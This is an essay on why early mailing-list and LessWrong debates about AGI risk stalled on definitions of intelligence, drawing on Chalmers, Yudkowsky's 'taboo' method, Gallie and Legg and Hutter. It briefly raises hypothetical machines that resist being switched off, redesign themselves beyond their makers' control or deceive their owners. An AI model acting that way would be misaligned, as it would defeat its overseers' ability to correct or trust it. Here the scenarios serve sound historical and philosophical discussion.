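# Why early online debates about AGI risk so often stalled on definitions of intelligence

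## Where the arguments took place, and who took part

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine able to do most of the mental work people can do, rather than one narrow task such as playing chess, though people still dispute the exact meaning. Laboratories and governments now consider whether such a machine would endanger its makers, but from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s people argued about it mainly on mailing lists, blogs and forums. Programmers, academics and enthusiasts took part, and they kept returning to what "intelligence" means.

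In a short exchange on the Extropians mailing list, for example, a subscriber named Colin Hales had defined intelligence as the capacity to recognise novelty, or extrapolate it from experience, and then to learn. On 20 January 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed instead "the ability to achieve a variety of complex goals", perhaps with "in complex environments" added (*intelligence*, Goertzel 2002). Goertzel wrote that this definition would be rigorous given a suitable mathematical account of complexity, but would be hard to fit onto an IQ test because the mathematics of complexity relies on "slippery things like Universal Turing Machines" (idealised computers that can run any program).

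Hales (2002) replied the same day in *RE: intelligence*, admitting to not having really considered measurability and asking permission to use Goertzel's wording in a book or journal. Hales also pasted in two dictionary entries, whose senses included the capacity for learning, military secrets and angels. Hales thought finding a standard against which to "calibrate" an AI was an interesting problem, and also suggested a sliding scale of consciousness, so that a machine watching a tank farm in Siberia need not be more aware than the job required.

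A debate counts as stalled here if it ends without either side stating or changing an expectation about what machines will do. This two-message exchange stalled by that standard, though it is a mild case, since Hales wanted wording for a publication, not a forecast. Neither correspondent named a behavior that would distinguish a machine meeting the definition from one failing it.

Four months earlier, a discussion on the same list had come closer to the subject of risk. The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI would come to dominate human intelligence, and Molloy (2001), in *Working Definition of Intelligence*, offered a definition to go with the warning, "the ability to solve problems and answer questions". Another subscriber, Mike Lorrey, objected that intelligence is not all there is to sentience. Molloy replied that nobody had said it was. His reply was almost entirely about who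 had assumed what. It mentioned Hawking's prediction, the one claim in the exchange about what machines would do, only in passing and did not assess it. Molloy's signature also listed "mind", "free will" and "human values" as useless hypotheses, which would have left little to discuss with anyone who thought the danger lay in what a machine valued.

### From Extropians to LessWrong

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation whose members hoped to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Max More, one of the institute's two founders, recalls in the Roots of Progress newsletter that they were graduate students with no money. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates the list to 1991 and credits it with hundreds of discussions in which people proposed ideas that Goertzel, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed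 in public. The list was large for its day. The post that introduced *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts the surviving archive at about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or 256,000 messages over twenty years with the successor list included.

AI was only one of the subjects discussed on the Extropians mailing list. *Extropians By Subject*, the archive's index for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages, with threads on Ebola, the Darwin Awards, a fast civilian computer and a prominent advocate of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). The economist Robin Hanson thought this breadth did harm. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge expected a "singularity", an upheaval that would come once technology created minds greater than human ones. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that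 the thousands of conversations already held about the singularity rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it critically. To remedy this, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and the Extropians list held an open debate for two weeks in September 1998. Hanson left it to readers to judge whether this had worked.

Others tried to keep discussion focused by starting separate lists. That same month a subscriber announced, in the thread *Singularity mailing list*, a list on minds and brains, with an emphasis on the nature of "superintelligence", a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The following April Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, opened another for people who wanted to bring the singularity about "as fast as possible". In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called Extropians the new list's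 parent and repeated three common complaints about it: too little on what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The charter therefore barred philosophy, ethics and any question that did not affect an immediate choice, and sent them back to Extropians. Arguments over the meaning of intelligence would have had to go there too, although Hanson had found it hard to keep people on one topic on that list.

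SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", came next. According to the participant's memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, the name came from Yudkowsky's view that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, followed in July of that year and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the memoir, an especially important question on SL4 was whether AGI would be safe by default or dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous and persuaded the participant, though not everyone.

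SL4's rules ought to have helped people stick to questions about the world. *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics over "rehashing the basics". A definition of intelligence could count as either an advanced topic or a basic one. The list was much smaller than its parent list. *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (Fox, 2008), a conference announcement forwarded to SL4, has a running number in its web address that suggests a total of roughly 19,000 messages up to then. SL4 also had a chat room where, by its own description, a dozen or more people were always present and newcomers could sometimes expect a friendlier reception than on the list.

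In 2004 Goertzel started two more lists, one for AGI and one for the singularity. The AGI list drew people who were trying to build an AGI, or at least had a design for one. But the lists' audiences overlapped. In June 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered Yudkowsky about two draft papers, one of them on AI and existential risk. He sent his reply, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), to SL4 and copied it to the AGI list, the successor to the Extropians list, and a transhumanist association's list. One argument could reach four groups of readers at once, each with its own habits of speech.

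Blogs then became the main venue. Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers, began in November 2006. In late 2008 the two used it for a long debate over whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario they nicknamed "foom". A book later collected posts by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, and its table of contents shows them answering one another essay by essay, at a length few e-mail threads could sustain.

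LessWrong, a community site seeded with Yudkowsky's posts, followed in February 2009. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces the site to Yudkowsky's frequent disappointment with how others reasoned on SL4. He had tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence), and concluded that general lessons in reasoning had to come before research on AI safety. Rice notes that the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI were banned as topics in the site's early days. The discussion still moved there, and Wei Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, told the members of an older list that LessWrong now took up most of the time Dai spent on online discussion. The site was busiest between 2011 and 2013, and drew over 15,000 pageviews a day at its peak. *A brief history of LessWrong* describes a steady decline in 2015 and 2016, before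 a new team took over in 2017.

### The people and their words

Eight people appear repeatedly in these debates. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute and wrote *Creating Friendly AI*. In the 2000s, "Friendly AI" meant both an AI designed to be reliably good for people and the project of building one. Goertzel, who with Yudkowsky was among the most persistent disputants, ran companies that aimed at general AI, first Webmind and then Novamente. By the time of the announcement that Fox forwarded, he was also director of research at Yudkowsky's institute. Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel and later cofounded the AI company DeepMind. Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, had a rival definition of intelligence and an AI design built on it. Richard Loosemore, a regular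 critic on the AGI list, dismissed definitions in terms of "agents" and "goals" as "sham science" during a quarrel there in 2007. Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin, proposed making AI safe by training it with reinforcement, which means rewarding good behaviour. Hanson, the economist, argued against Yudkowsky in the 2008 debate.

Much of what divided them is now called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The term is broader than Friendly AI, because a system can be aligned with a user whose aims are bad for everybody else.

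Even the term AGI arose from a minor problem with wording. Goertzel was editing a book of chapters by researchers with ambitions beyond narrow programs, under the working title "Real AI". In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel explained that the title was too edgy, "since after all, narrow AI is also real AI". Friends suggested alternatives, and Legg's stuck. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love it but liked the other suggestions less. He also recalls learning some years later that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had already used the phrase.

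People who agreed on the label still disagreed about what it meant. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book, equated general intelligence with "the ability to learn anything", whereas Goertzel's definition from that January is about achieving goals and does not mention learning. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, preferred "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", and observed that the working definitions then in use were not equivalent and sometimes not even compatible. At least some arguments about the word mattered in practice, because a definition sets the objective of a research programme, and two people who define the word differently may be building different things and expecting different dangers from them.

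### Nothing to test

None of these people had a working machine with general intelligence to use as an example. Goertzel (2001) promoted a design for one in *Webmind*, but conceded that creating programs with general intelligence was "still basically the stuff of science fiction". In January 2002, someone on Extropians asked what a start-up might produce in six months that it could sell. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: rambling question on AI* that it would be a toy program "totally off the development path to general AI".

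The most exact proposal available was AIXI, but nobody could run it. In an AGI-list message preserved on Hutter's website in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, Goertzel explains that the full version may need infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. A bounded version, AIXItl, avoids the infinities by considering only programs up to a fixed length. But he says it essentially works by evaluating every one of those programs and running the best, and that this overhead makes it useless as a practical way to build an AGI. Another message in the same collection disputes this pessimism and estimates that human-level AGI would be tractable on silicon, but neither writer could build such a system to settle the disagreement.

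A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its makers usually train it further to follow instructions. Today, anyone who doubts that a language model grasps an ambiguous request can type one in and read the reply. In 2002, people with the same doubt about AI had to argue from analogies with people or animals, or from the definition of "intelligence".

Still, the lack of a test does not fully explain the stalling. People can state expectations about machines that do not yet exist, as Hawking did and as Yudkowsky did on SL4. But without a test, vagueness had no penalty. Someone who used "intelligence" in two senses in one message would not see a machine behave in a way that fitted only one of them. Some participants saw the danger of vagueness themselves. At the Singularity Summit of 2007, Yudkowsky begged the audience, "for the love of cute kittens", to define "singularity"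 if they used it at all. Corwin, reporting on the event, thought defining intelligence was perhaps more important, since it is hard to discuss an "intelligence explosion" coherently without first saying what is going to explode.

### What the archives can show

The written record is large but has gaps, the biggest at the beginning. In June 1999 a long-standing member, Harvey Newstrom, mentioned that Extropians had once been open only to paying members, who were not allowed to share posts with outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied the same day, "Eliezer, relax!" More had kept practically everything since 1991 or 1992. But Muehlhauser reports that subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private, and that getting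 everyone's permission to publish them would be nearly impossible. The public mirror does hold some posts from 1996 and 1997, though the person who set it up was puzzled as to why. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* found no complete archive. Dates also need care, because the index for August 2000 lists its contents as running from July 1996 to February 2036.

The surviving record also overrepresents people who posted often. Sandberg (2002), in *List sociograms*, mapped who replied to whom on Extropians and found a fairly small core of heavy posters who responded strongly to each other, surrounded by a ring of regulars and then a halo of occasional contributors. On 1 August 2002 the core consisted of five people in "a somewhat heated exchange". Sandberg judged that several of the most influential members were outside the core. A reader who samples the archive by volume will therefore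 keep meeting the same few quarrels, and will hardly notice a subscriber who was persuaded by a good argument but wrote nothing. Sampling the best-known threads also favours quarrels, because people link to memorable fights years later but seldom to threads that quickly reached agreement.

A count of threads by topic would correct for some of this, but nobody seems to have published one. The interactive Extropians archive groups its messages into labelled clusters and tags them by keyword. This makes it easy to find messages that mention intelligence, but not to tell which threads stalled on the word and which used it in passing. We therefore have to judge how often the debates stalled from examples, which people usually kept for a reason. Hutter's page of AGI-list messages, for instance, is a selection about AIXI, his own theory.

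## How to tell a quarrel over a word from a disagreement about the world

When Molloy and Lorrey argued on the Extropians list about intelligence and sentience, neither made clear whether they expected different things from a machine or merely used the two words differently. If they only used the words differently, they were having a verbal dispute, which is a disagreement that disappears once both sides say what they mean by a word. In a well-known example from the philosopher William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk always stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

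In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers considers a sentence that one person accepts and another rejects. Their dispute is verbal if they disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence, and if they disagree about the sentence wholly because of that. The word "wholly" matters because many disputes are only partly verbal and also involve a real difference. Chalmers applies the label to disputes between particular people, not to questions themselves, so "Could a machine be intelligent?" may be a verbal matter for one pair of subscribers and a factual one for another.

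Chalmers finds it too narrow to define a verbal dispute as two people making different claims in the same words. Suppose both people use "going round" to mean whatever their community means by it. Then they mean the same thing and one of them is wrong about what that is, yet their quarrel is as pointless as if they had meant different things. Disputes in which someone appeals to the dictionary, as Hales did on Extropians, are of this kind. Hales could have learned from a dictionary how English speakers use "intelligence", but not what an AI would do.

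### Barring the word

It is often hard to find out whether two people mean the same thing, since few of us can define the words we use. Chalmers therefore recommends a test that needs no definitions, the "method of elimination":

1. Bar the suspect word, together with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word over which the two people still disagree, and not just verbally. This sentence has to be part of the original dispute. That is, if they came to agree that it was true, reasonable people would also agree that the original sentence was true, and likewise if they came to agree that it was false.
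3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they find none, it was verbal, with one exception.

People in these communities came to call a sentence that meets the condition in step 2 a crux, meaning a claim that would change someone's mind if it were settled. Chalmers contrasts two cases. People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife. If people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet drop the word "planet", it is hard to find anything about Pluto that they still disagree on.

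As a shortcut for arguments of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions of it. Goertzel's definition would become intelligence₁, the ability to achieve a variety of complex goals, and Voss's intelligence₂, the ability to learn anything. Goertzel and Voss could then ask whether a machine might have a lot of one and little of the other, or whether a machine with a lot of intelligence₁ would be hard to switch off. If they gave the same answers to all such questions, they would disagree only about which ability to call "intelligence", which Chalmers thinks matters little. He would rather ask what role people want X to play, and then what could play it.

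The exception concerns words so basic that no simpler words can replace them. Chalmers's candidates include "ought", "conscious" and "exist". Two people might agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. They could not state their difference in other words, but Chalmers, who believes there are facts about consciousness beyond those about behaviour and the brain, denies that this makes the dispute verbal. Other philosophers disagree with him. In debates about AI risk, a subscriber who refused to call a machine intelligent because it had no inner experience might have had a real disagreement with the others about the world, while expecting exactly the same behaviour from the machine. Settling that disagreement would not have told anyone how much danger to expect.

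### The falling tree and the hemlock

Yudkowsky had described nearly the same method on Overcoming Bias three years before Chalmers's paper came out. Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, calls the two versions almost identical. Reason adds that critics who dismiss Yudkowsky's ideas because philosophers like James anticipated them should be as hard on academic philosophers, since Chalmers's paper does little more than extend what James had said a century earlier. Yudkowsky's version is less careful than Chalmers's about exceptions, but it describes well how these quarrels develop.

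In *Disputing Definitions* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Albert and Barry argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. At first they talk about the forest. Albert points out that the trunk hits the ground and sends vibrations through the air, and Barry replies that nobody hears anything. They trade insults, and then neither can back down without losing face. Each declares himself right "by definition". Albert argues that everyone calls a computer file of stored vibrations a sound file. They consult a dictionary, which lists both senses, and finish by arguing over who may decide what common usage is. They agree throughout about practically everything that happens in the forest, but they don't feel that they agree. Yudkowsky writes that he had seen more than one conversation about cognitive science go the same way.

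The two can resolve the dispute by describing the event in plainer terms. The tree produces acoustic vibrations and no auditory experience, and neither person doubted that. Yudkowsky also advises people to keep track of some testable proposition that they are arguing about. He says this would end a substantial fraction of such disputes, though not all.

*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) named the practice after a party game in which players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it or certain related words. To taboo a word is to ban it and its synonyms, and see whether any disagreement is left. The test can dissolve a disagreement, but it can also uncover one that a shared word was hiding. In Yudkowsky's example, Albert classes Socrates among things that will die after drinking hemlock, and Barry classes him among things that will survive. If each uses the word "human" for his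 own category, both will say that Socrates is human and may never notice that they disagree about what the hemlock will do.

Yudkowsky's own example from AI is a disagreement hidden by a shared term. He guesses that if you ask a group of futurists whether we will have artificial intelligence in thirty years, at least half will say yes and congratulate one another on the consensus. He then bars "artificial intelligence", along with words like "computers" and "think", and asks them what they expect to see. One futurist might describe software that takes dictation and drives a car on a clear road. Another might describe a program that redesigns itself until its makers can no longer follow or stop it. Both said yes, but only the second expects an emergency. Chalmers calls this mere verbal agreement. A shared term can also hide agreement, since someone who answers no may be picturing the same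 software as the first futurist but declining to call it intelligent.

Hales adopted Goertzel's definition within a day, but nothing in their messages shows that they had the same machine in mind. A reader now can't run the test on them properly, because it works best on people who can be asked what they would expect to see. For a thread that ended twenty years ago, we have to judge from whatever expectations the participants wrote down.

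### Choosing a different word

Some people tried to end the quarrel by declaring what "intelligence" meant. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011), a chapter of an online book on the intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving AI), opens with a story of Yudkowsky's. As he remembered it, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had argued on a panel that no machine could be intelligent because it was only a machine. Yudkowsky lost patience and asked whether a program would still not be intelligent if it rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew off to Alpha Centauri to build a shell around the star.

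The scenario still uses the disputed word. Lanier could have answered that the program would be extraordinary but not intelligent, and they would have been arguing over a word again, as in the falling tree example. To find out whether they disagreed about the world, Yudkowsky needed to ask whether such a program could exist.

The chapter then builds a definition. It takes common features from seventy-one definitions that Legg had collected, and arrives at an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A difficulty follows at once. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could achieve many more goals, yet we would hardly call them more intelligent. So the chapter divides by what the agent uses up:

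intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

"Optimization power" here means roughly the ability to steer events towards a goal, and the chapter calls the whole quantity "efficient cross-domain optimization". Readers can keep whatever definition of intelligence they like, as they only have to read the word as short for this phrase in the rest of the chapter.

A stipulation like this is useful because readers can hold the writer to it, but it differs from what Yudkowsky recommended in *Taboo Your Words*. He warned there against inventing a new word to replace the old one, and told readers to describe outward observables and interior mechanisms instead. In *Disputing Definitions*, he had allowed Albert and Barry to coin "alberzle" and "bargulum" for their two senses of "sound". The two pieces of advice are consistent if a new word is safe only after both sides have described what it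 stands for, as Albert and Barry had. Readers of the 2011 chapter knew what to divide by what, but they could still disagree about what counts as a resource, or whether a program that designs aircraft wings in a simulation is steering events.

In 2012, the LessWrong thread *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* asked readers for arguments that a superintelligence could have nearly any motivation, as Bostrom had proposed. A commenter called cousin_it described several conversations with people who thought a smart AI would know right from wrong. Each time, cousin_it would tell them to forget the word "intelligence" and imagine a machine that examines every possible action and takes whichever leads to the most paperclips. They would object that such a machine was not truly intelligent. When cousin_it replied that definitions didn't matter if somebody could build the machine, they would concede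 that it could be very dangerous.

We have only cousin_it's account of these conversations, but they are a fair example of the test working. Removing the word leaves a claim about a machine, though the claim is still unsettled. Another commenter asked why someone worried about unintelligent but super-efficient machines should take the worry to AI researchers, who were generally trying to build something else. The answer depends on which kinds of machine people can build and will want to build, whatever anyone calls them.

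Someone then suggested replacing "AI" with "outcome pump", and Paul Crowley offered "a really powerful optimization process". The LessWrong Wiki's *Really powerful optimization process* explains that "artificial intelligence" can suggest something like a person, while a machine that was neither humanlike nor sentient might still change the future drastically. One commenter objected that the new phrase assumed its conclusion, and compared it to renaming the Moon the "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball" during a debate about whether it is made of Gouda. A defender thought it odd to complain about this phrase and not about "artificial intelligence", which brought its own assumptions.

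Another exchange went worse. A commenter called Dmytry argued that the phrase made people picture a process that changes its surroundings to reach a result fixed in advance. Dmytry thought this described a frightening AI and nothing that people normally call intelligent, so they might as well say "scary AI" and agree that it was scary by definition. The other party replied that they had never offered the phrase as a definition of intelligence, and asked how Dmytry would decide whether an unknown object, such as mould in a refrigerator or a program, was intelligent. Dmytry's answer was about choosing well from a vast number of possible actions. When the other party restated this to check it, Dmytry suspected an attempt to twist the words, and the other party soon gave up.

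They had come close to a real disagreement. Dmytry had pointed out that a program which perfects a wing inside a simulator does nothing to any real wing, and that to act on the world it would have to build a model of the world and tie its goals to that model. This is a claim about how machines work, and people could have argued about it without using the words "intelligence" or "optimization". Instead, they spent most of their messages on what each other had meant.

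### When a word is worth arguing over

Some philosophers think that in an important group of cases it is a mistake to stop arguing about a word and move on. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) discusses arguments about what counts as art, democracy or Christian doctrine, which continue even after everyone sees that different groups use the words differently. Gallie held that such disputes are genuine, and that respectable arguments and evidence can sustain them even though no argument can resolve them.

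To show how this is possible, he imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team relies on speed, others on direction or spin, and the champions are whoever plays the game best. Supporters of every team call their own side the true champions and try to win others over. Gallie says a word behaves like "champions" in such a game when it meets several conditions. It must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and it must be able to change with circumstances in ways nobody can foresee. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the word, and have some grasp of their reasons.

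Gallie anticipated the objection that the teams might be playing different games and confusing two concepts because they share a word. He replied that the teams all accept a common exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that everyone agrees played the game the right way, but have drawn different lessons from it.

"Intelligence" fits Gallie's conditions surprisingly well. People use the word as praise, what it describes has many parts, and everyone in these debates could point to humans as the exemplar. Voss gave most weight to our learning, Goertzel to our success at complex goals, and Wang to our ability to cope with too little knowledge and too few resources. On Gallie's view, each could reasonably go on defending his choice after hearing the others. The word fits less well when researchers want it to name a quantity they can measure. Gallie doubted that any purely descriptive concept could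 meet his conditions, so a formula for intelligence that nobody took as praise would fall outside his account.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that two people can genuinely disagree even when they mean different things by a word, because they may be negotiating, usually without saying so, over how best to use it. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Some ways of using a word are better than others, and it can matter a good deal which one wins. Chalmers accepts some of this. He notes that it makes a practical difference which acts people call torture, and that philosophers compete for the word "meaning" partly because the word attracts people to study whatever it names.

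The same could be true of "superintelligence". If most people take the word to imply wisdom, they will infer that a superintelligent machine would behave well, so a writer who wants to warn them has good reason to contest that usage. In cousin_it's conversations, the machine was no longer called "intelligent" but was still understood to be just as powerful. That ended the argument, but the other person could still believe that anything truly intelligent would be safe.

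Marques, however, argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiations, or disputes over how a word should be used, are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Such a negotiation can also stall if the participants don't realise they are having one. They will offer evidence about machines or dictionaries when they need to explain what would go wrong if people used the word the other way. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, people should declare it over. Someone who wrongly calls a dispute verbal may therefore end a discussion while the participants still disagree about machines.

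### Possible reasons for the stalling

The arguments about AI could plausibly have stalled for several reasons. These could all be true at once, and each would leave somewhat different evidence in the archives.

The simplest explanation for these quarrels is that nobody had a system to test. If this was the main cause, they should have faded once capable systems appeared, but they have not entirely. A post from July 2023, when anyone could talk to a language model, links to *Taboo Your Words* and is titled *Whether LLMs "understand" anything is mostly a terminological dispute*.

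Another possibility is that people were defending their research programmes. Someone who has spent years on a design that learns from experience has little reason to accept a definition of intelligence that leaves out learning. Wang argued that a definition should guide research, and anyone who believes that would have to abandon their research plan if they gave up their definition. If this explanation is right, participants' definitions should match what they were building, and those who weren't building anything should have been more willing to change theirs.

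Or the trouble may have come from "intelligent" being a compliment. People don't like to give it to a machine that covers the world in paperclips, just as they might hesitate to call a very efficient swindler wise. The sign would be that someone agrees about everything the machine could do but still won't call it intelligent, as happened in cousin_it's conversations.

Some definitions also contained the conclusion. A superintelligence is safe by definition if intelligence includes good moral judgement, and dangerous by definition if intelligence means the power to force the world into a chosen state. Yudkowsky's complaint about Albert and Barry applies to both definitions. Whatever is true by definition is true in every possible world, so it can't help us work out which world we live in. To spot this kind of argument, a reader can look for the words "truly" and "by definition" where someone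 has asked for evidence.

Finally, the replacements may have been no clearer than the original. "Goals", "complex environments" and "optimization" all need explaining too, and in May 2012 a LessWrong post urged people to work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI". If unclear substitutes were to blame, we would expect threads to change their vocabulary but continue the same quarrel, as the 2012 thread did. That thread also counts a little against the idea that words of praise were the only problem, since Crowley's phrase was meant to be neutral. However, Dmytry complained that "optimal" was a positive word.

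## Intelligence as success at achieving goals

In 2002 Hales took barely a day to accept Goertzel's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals. When Goertzel repeated it in 2007, he met more resistance. The argument ran from late April to mid-May, first on his list about the singularity and then on his AGI list. Much of it was about whether anyone can say what a goal is without already knowing what intelligence is.

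### The quarrel of April and May 2007

The exchange began on 24 April, when a subscriber asked people who were building AGIs what evidence they had that their designs would work. Goertzel replied that he had no proof for Novamente, only some mathematical conjectures that looked plausible, and that the Wright brothers had not proved their aeroplane would fly before they built it. Another subscriber thought the main obstacle was defining AGI. Goertzel called this a red herring, since people could spend hours playing with the difference between a cup and a bowl.

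Mike Tintner strongly disagreed. He thought the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's, had been popular because it focused people's minds. His own rough definition was of a machine that starts with an incomplete idea of how to reach its goals and invents new steps and rules as it goes along. His example was a robot footballer that would learn a few principles, watch some games, and then find its own ways to score. It could then pick up hockey and basketball the same way.

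Goertzel answered that he had already published a definition in a 1993 book, "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", along with some mathematics that measured a thing's complexity by the amount of pattern in it. He doubted that this had brought anyone much closer to AGI. He argued that only a machine with infinite computing resources could be truly general, so a practical definition has to name particular goals and environments, such as getting good grades at online universities, where some classes would require essays and live discussion as well as exams. Another subscriber suggested drawing up a thousand tasks of graded difficulty and testing a machine on a hundred of them.

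These suggestions were promising because two people could have bet on them. One might have predicted that a machine able to earn a degree online could also run a company or deceive its owners, and the other might have denied it. But Loosemore turned the discussion to the word "goal". He objected that it can only be defined subjectively, because it takes another intelligence to interpret what counts as a goal. Even "getting good grades", he argued, would need an entire intelligence to interpret it. If a definition depends on an intelligent judge anyway, he asked, why not define intelligence as whatever an intelligent system would call intelligent?

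On 26 April Loosemore told another opponent that every definition he had heard had one of three faults. It might contain a term that only an intelligence could interpret, which made it circular. It might be so broad that any algorithm that optimized anything counted as intelligent. Or, like Hutter's, it might be pure mathematics that nobody could check against real cases, which he likened to using measure theory to define a unicorn. He accepted that a scientific definition can extend a word's ordinary meaning, as happened with gravity, but not that it can make a mockery of that meaning. He said he would waste no more time on the matter until someone produced a definition without these faults.

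Wang took up the challenge on 15 May. He agreed that people who spent all their time on definitions would never reach AGI, but thought the definition AI researchers accept determines their research goals and how they judge everyone else's work. He argued that researchers go in different directions because they copy different aspects of human intelligence, the only widely accepted example. Wang made the same case in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, where he called a definition the cornerstone of a research paradigm.

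Wang held that a good definition is clear, simple, instructive and close to everyday usage, and that any choice is a compromise because these requirements often conflict. He defined intelligence as "the ability to adapt and work with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that meets this definition has finite computing capacity, is open to observations and tasks that are new to it, responds in real time and learns from experience. Wang had designed his program, NARS, to fit the definition.

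Wang then answered Loosemore's charges. He agreed that defining intelligence by "mind" or "thinking" would achieve little, but argued that "goal" is a much simpler and clearer concept than "intelligence". Recognising a goal does take intelligence, he conceded, but human intelligence created all human concepts, so Loosemore's standard would make every meaningful definition circular. He also agreed that a definition can be too broad, because if all computers are already intelligent, the label "AI" adds nothing to computer science. He therefore didn't count a thermostat as intelligent, or an algorithm that finds the best answer by trying every possibility. He cared whether a system solves problems by design or by learning, so he didn't think Windows XP was more intelligent than Windows 3.1, even though it could do far more.

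Wang thought that Loosemore had conflated two complaints about Hutter's mathematics, one about its formality and one about its assumptions. He considered the first unfair, because Hutter had made the relation between his mathematics and computers quite clear. He treated the second differently, because a formal model can assume either infinite or finite resources, and he thought finite resources were closer to reality.

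Tintner replied that the field needed two definitions. Psychologists had long distinguished "crystallised" intelligence, roughly the knowledge and skills someone has acquired, from "fluid" intelligence, which deals with unfamiliar problems. He compared the first to narrow AI and the second to AGI. He thought IQ tests mostly measured the kind that narrow AI could already manage, whereas writing an essay on the causes of the French Revolution would take an AGI. Wang, who had not met the distinction, asked for a reference, and Tintner sent about a page of them. Several described fluid intelligence as an innate ability that doesn't depend on experience, which fitted badly with Tintner's idea of a machine that learns new sports. Pei Wang (2007) replied that if the difference was only between innate and acquired ability, nobody needed two types of intelligence, since many AGI designs, including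 NARS, could handle both.

That reply is the latest message in the exchange that is easy to trace. In it, Wang dealt only with the pasted definitions and didn't answer Tintner's main question, which was how to tell a machine that copes with new kinds of problems from one that doesn't. By the standard used so far, the quarrel had stalled, because although Wang had stated his position carefully and Loosemore had explained exactly what he objected to, neither had named any machine behavior that he expected and the other didn't.

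### From seventy definitions to a formula

While people on the mailing lists argued, Legg and Hutter were trying to settle the definition of intelligence mathematically. The journal version of their paper, Legg and Hutter (2007), was under review from September 2006 until August 2007, and the argument took place in the middle of that period. In June 2007 they also released a survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, which the 2011 chapter on tabooing "intelligence" later drew on. It contained some seventy definitions, and they believed it was the largest and best-referenced collection in existence.

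In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for common features in ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. All ten described an individual dealing with some environment. Most mentioned success or adaptation, which implies that the individual has some aim. The emphasis on learning implied that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out reasoning, planning and memory, which they regarded as things that might produce this ability.

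The next problem was how to give an arbitrary machine a goal. A tester can't assume that every machine understands language, so Legg and Hutter borrowed the method of animal trainers, who train with rewards. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's only fixed goal is to collect as much reward as possible, but a tester can attach the reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else.

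In their simplest example, somebody tosses two coins and the player earns a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads will come up. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head is right half the time, and one who always guesses none, or always guesses two, is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change strategy.

Success in a single round is a poor guide to intelligence, and Legg and Hutter illustrated this with a game. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" for each one. Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore scored agents by their expected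 reward, so that luck averages out.

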